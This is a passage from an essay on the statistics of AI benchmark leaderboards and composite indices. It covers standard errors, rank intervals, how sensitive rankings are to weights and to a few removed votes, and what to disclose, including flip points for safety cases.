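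The reason is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of units. Suppose one model leads another by an average of one point. If the differences on single answers have a standard deviation of 50 points, 570,000 answers give a standard error of 0.07 points, so the lead seems certain. If the leads in the 57 subjects have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error is 0.8 points, and the lead could be luck. The first calculation applies to these exact questions and prompts, and the second to other subjects of the same kind.

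A buyer who regards the 57 subjects as a sample of future work should use the second calculation. If the buyer cares about exactly those subjects, the differences between them are not sampling error, but they still affect the verdict through the weights. For example, the models were almost indistinguishable on virology but fell into several groups on clinical knowledge. When Neuhof and Benjamini ignored accuracy differences of less than two percentage points, the intervals overlapped under all three calculations.

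Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, extend the idea to tasks that nobody has run. They calculate a model's rank interval on each existing task, sort the limits and cut off the extremes to predict the model's rank on a new task. The prediction is valid if the new task comes from the same pool as the old ones. With three tests, as in the invented table, the method can't guarantee even a 50% chance that an interval narrower than the whole ranking will contain the model's rank on a new task.

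Small changes inside a component can matter as well. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) showed that minor changes to multiple-choice tests, such as reordering the answers, altered the ranking of language models. A worst-case search can also target the data. The Decoder reports a study by researchers from MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 user ratings changed the leader on LMArena, a site where people compare AI answers. Removing two ratings at random would almost never do this, but two mistaken or dishonest votes could. Neither study tests the rule for combining components, so an index could pass both checks and still depend heavily on its weights.

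### Who publishes such tests

All five indices described here, which cover countries, languages and organizations, include some test of their own rule for combining scores. Such tests are less common for the assessments that shape debates about the leading AI models and their developers. Two of six prominent ones have substantial published checks. Ho and colleagues refitted the model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index on random selections of benchmarks and with a different curve, and METR has tested how its time horizons change with several choices of method.

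There appears to be no comparable published test for the other four: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks and Anthropic's risk reports. The published component results for the first three are enough for outsiders to do part of such a test. Anthropic's risk reports are harder to recalculate because most of their steps are in words.

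This kind of testing is weakest for safety cases. Barrett and colleagues compared two ways of combining confidence, but used an invented example. No public safety case for a released model seems to show how its conclusion would change if its claims were combined differently.

### What to disclose

Readers can check a verdict themselves if they have the component scores and the exact rule. They also need the *flip points*, the values at which the verdict changes, and the reasons for the rule, so that they can judge which alternatives are defensible for their own purpose. For the invented comparison, all of this fits into a short table.

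| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | A is first with an average of 66.7, ahead of B (65.7) and C (65.3) |
| Profile | A: 90, 70, 40. B: 66, 66, 65. C: 50, 94, 52 |
| Rule | Raw percentages, equal weights, arithmetic mean, no cutoffs |
| Reasons | The buyer's work is divided equally among the three kinds of task, and a failure in one doesn't spoil the others |
| Flip points for the weights, with the other two tests equal | C leads if test 1 counts for less than 31.0% or test 2 for more than 36.8%. B leads if test 3 counts for more than 35.9% or test 2 for less than 11.1% |
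| Other flip points | B leads with a geometric mean, with a chance correction on test 3, or if A loses more than three points on any one test |
| Random weights | A wins under 39% of all weightings, C under 34% and B under 27% |

An assessment should show the profile of component scores next to the total, because a buyer who sees A's 40 on test 3 may decide that the average is the wrong rule. The component scores should keep their decimals and include error margins. An organization can publish all of this and still keep its test questions private.

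For a buyer whose work is divided equally, A remains the right choice despite the 39%, as long as the scores are accurate. Other buyers can use the flip points to see how far their work must depart from an equal division before they should choose B or C.

A safety case also needs to report its flip points, which are the premises whose failure would overturn the conclusion and, where the developer has estimated probabilities, the values at which the risk would become unacceptable. For instance, if a case depends on detecting attacks within one day, it should show whether the conclusion would still hold if detection took two.
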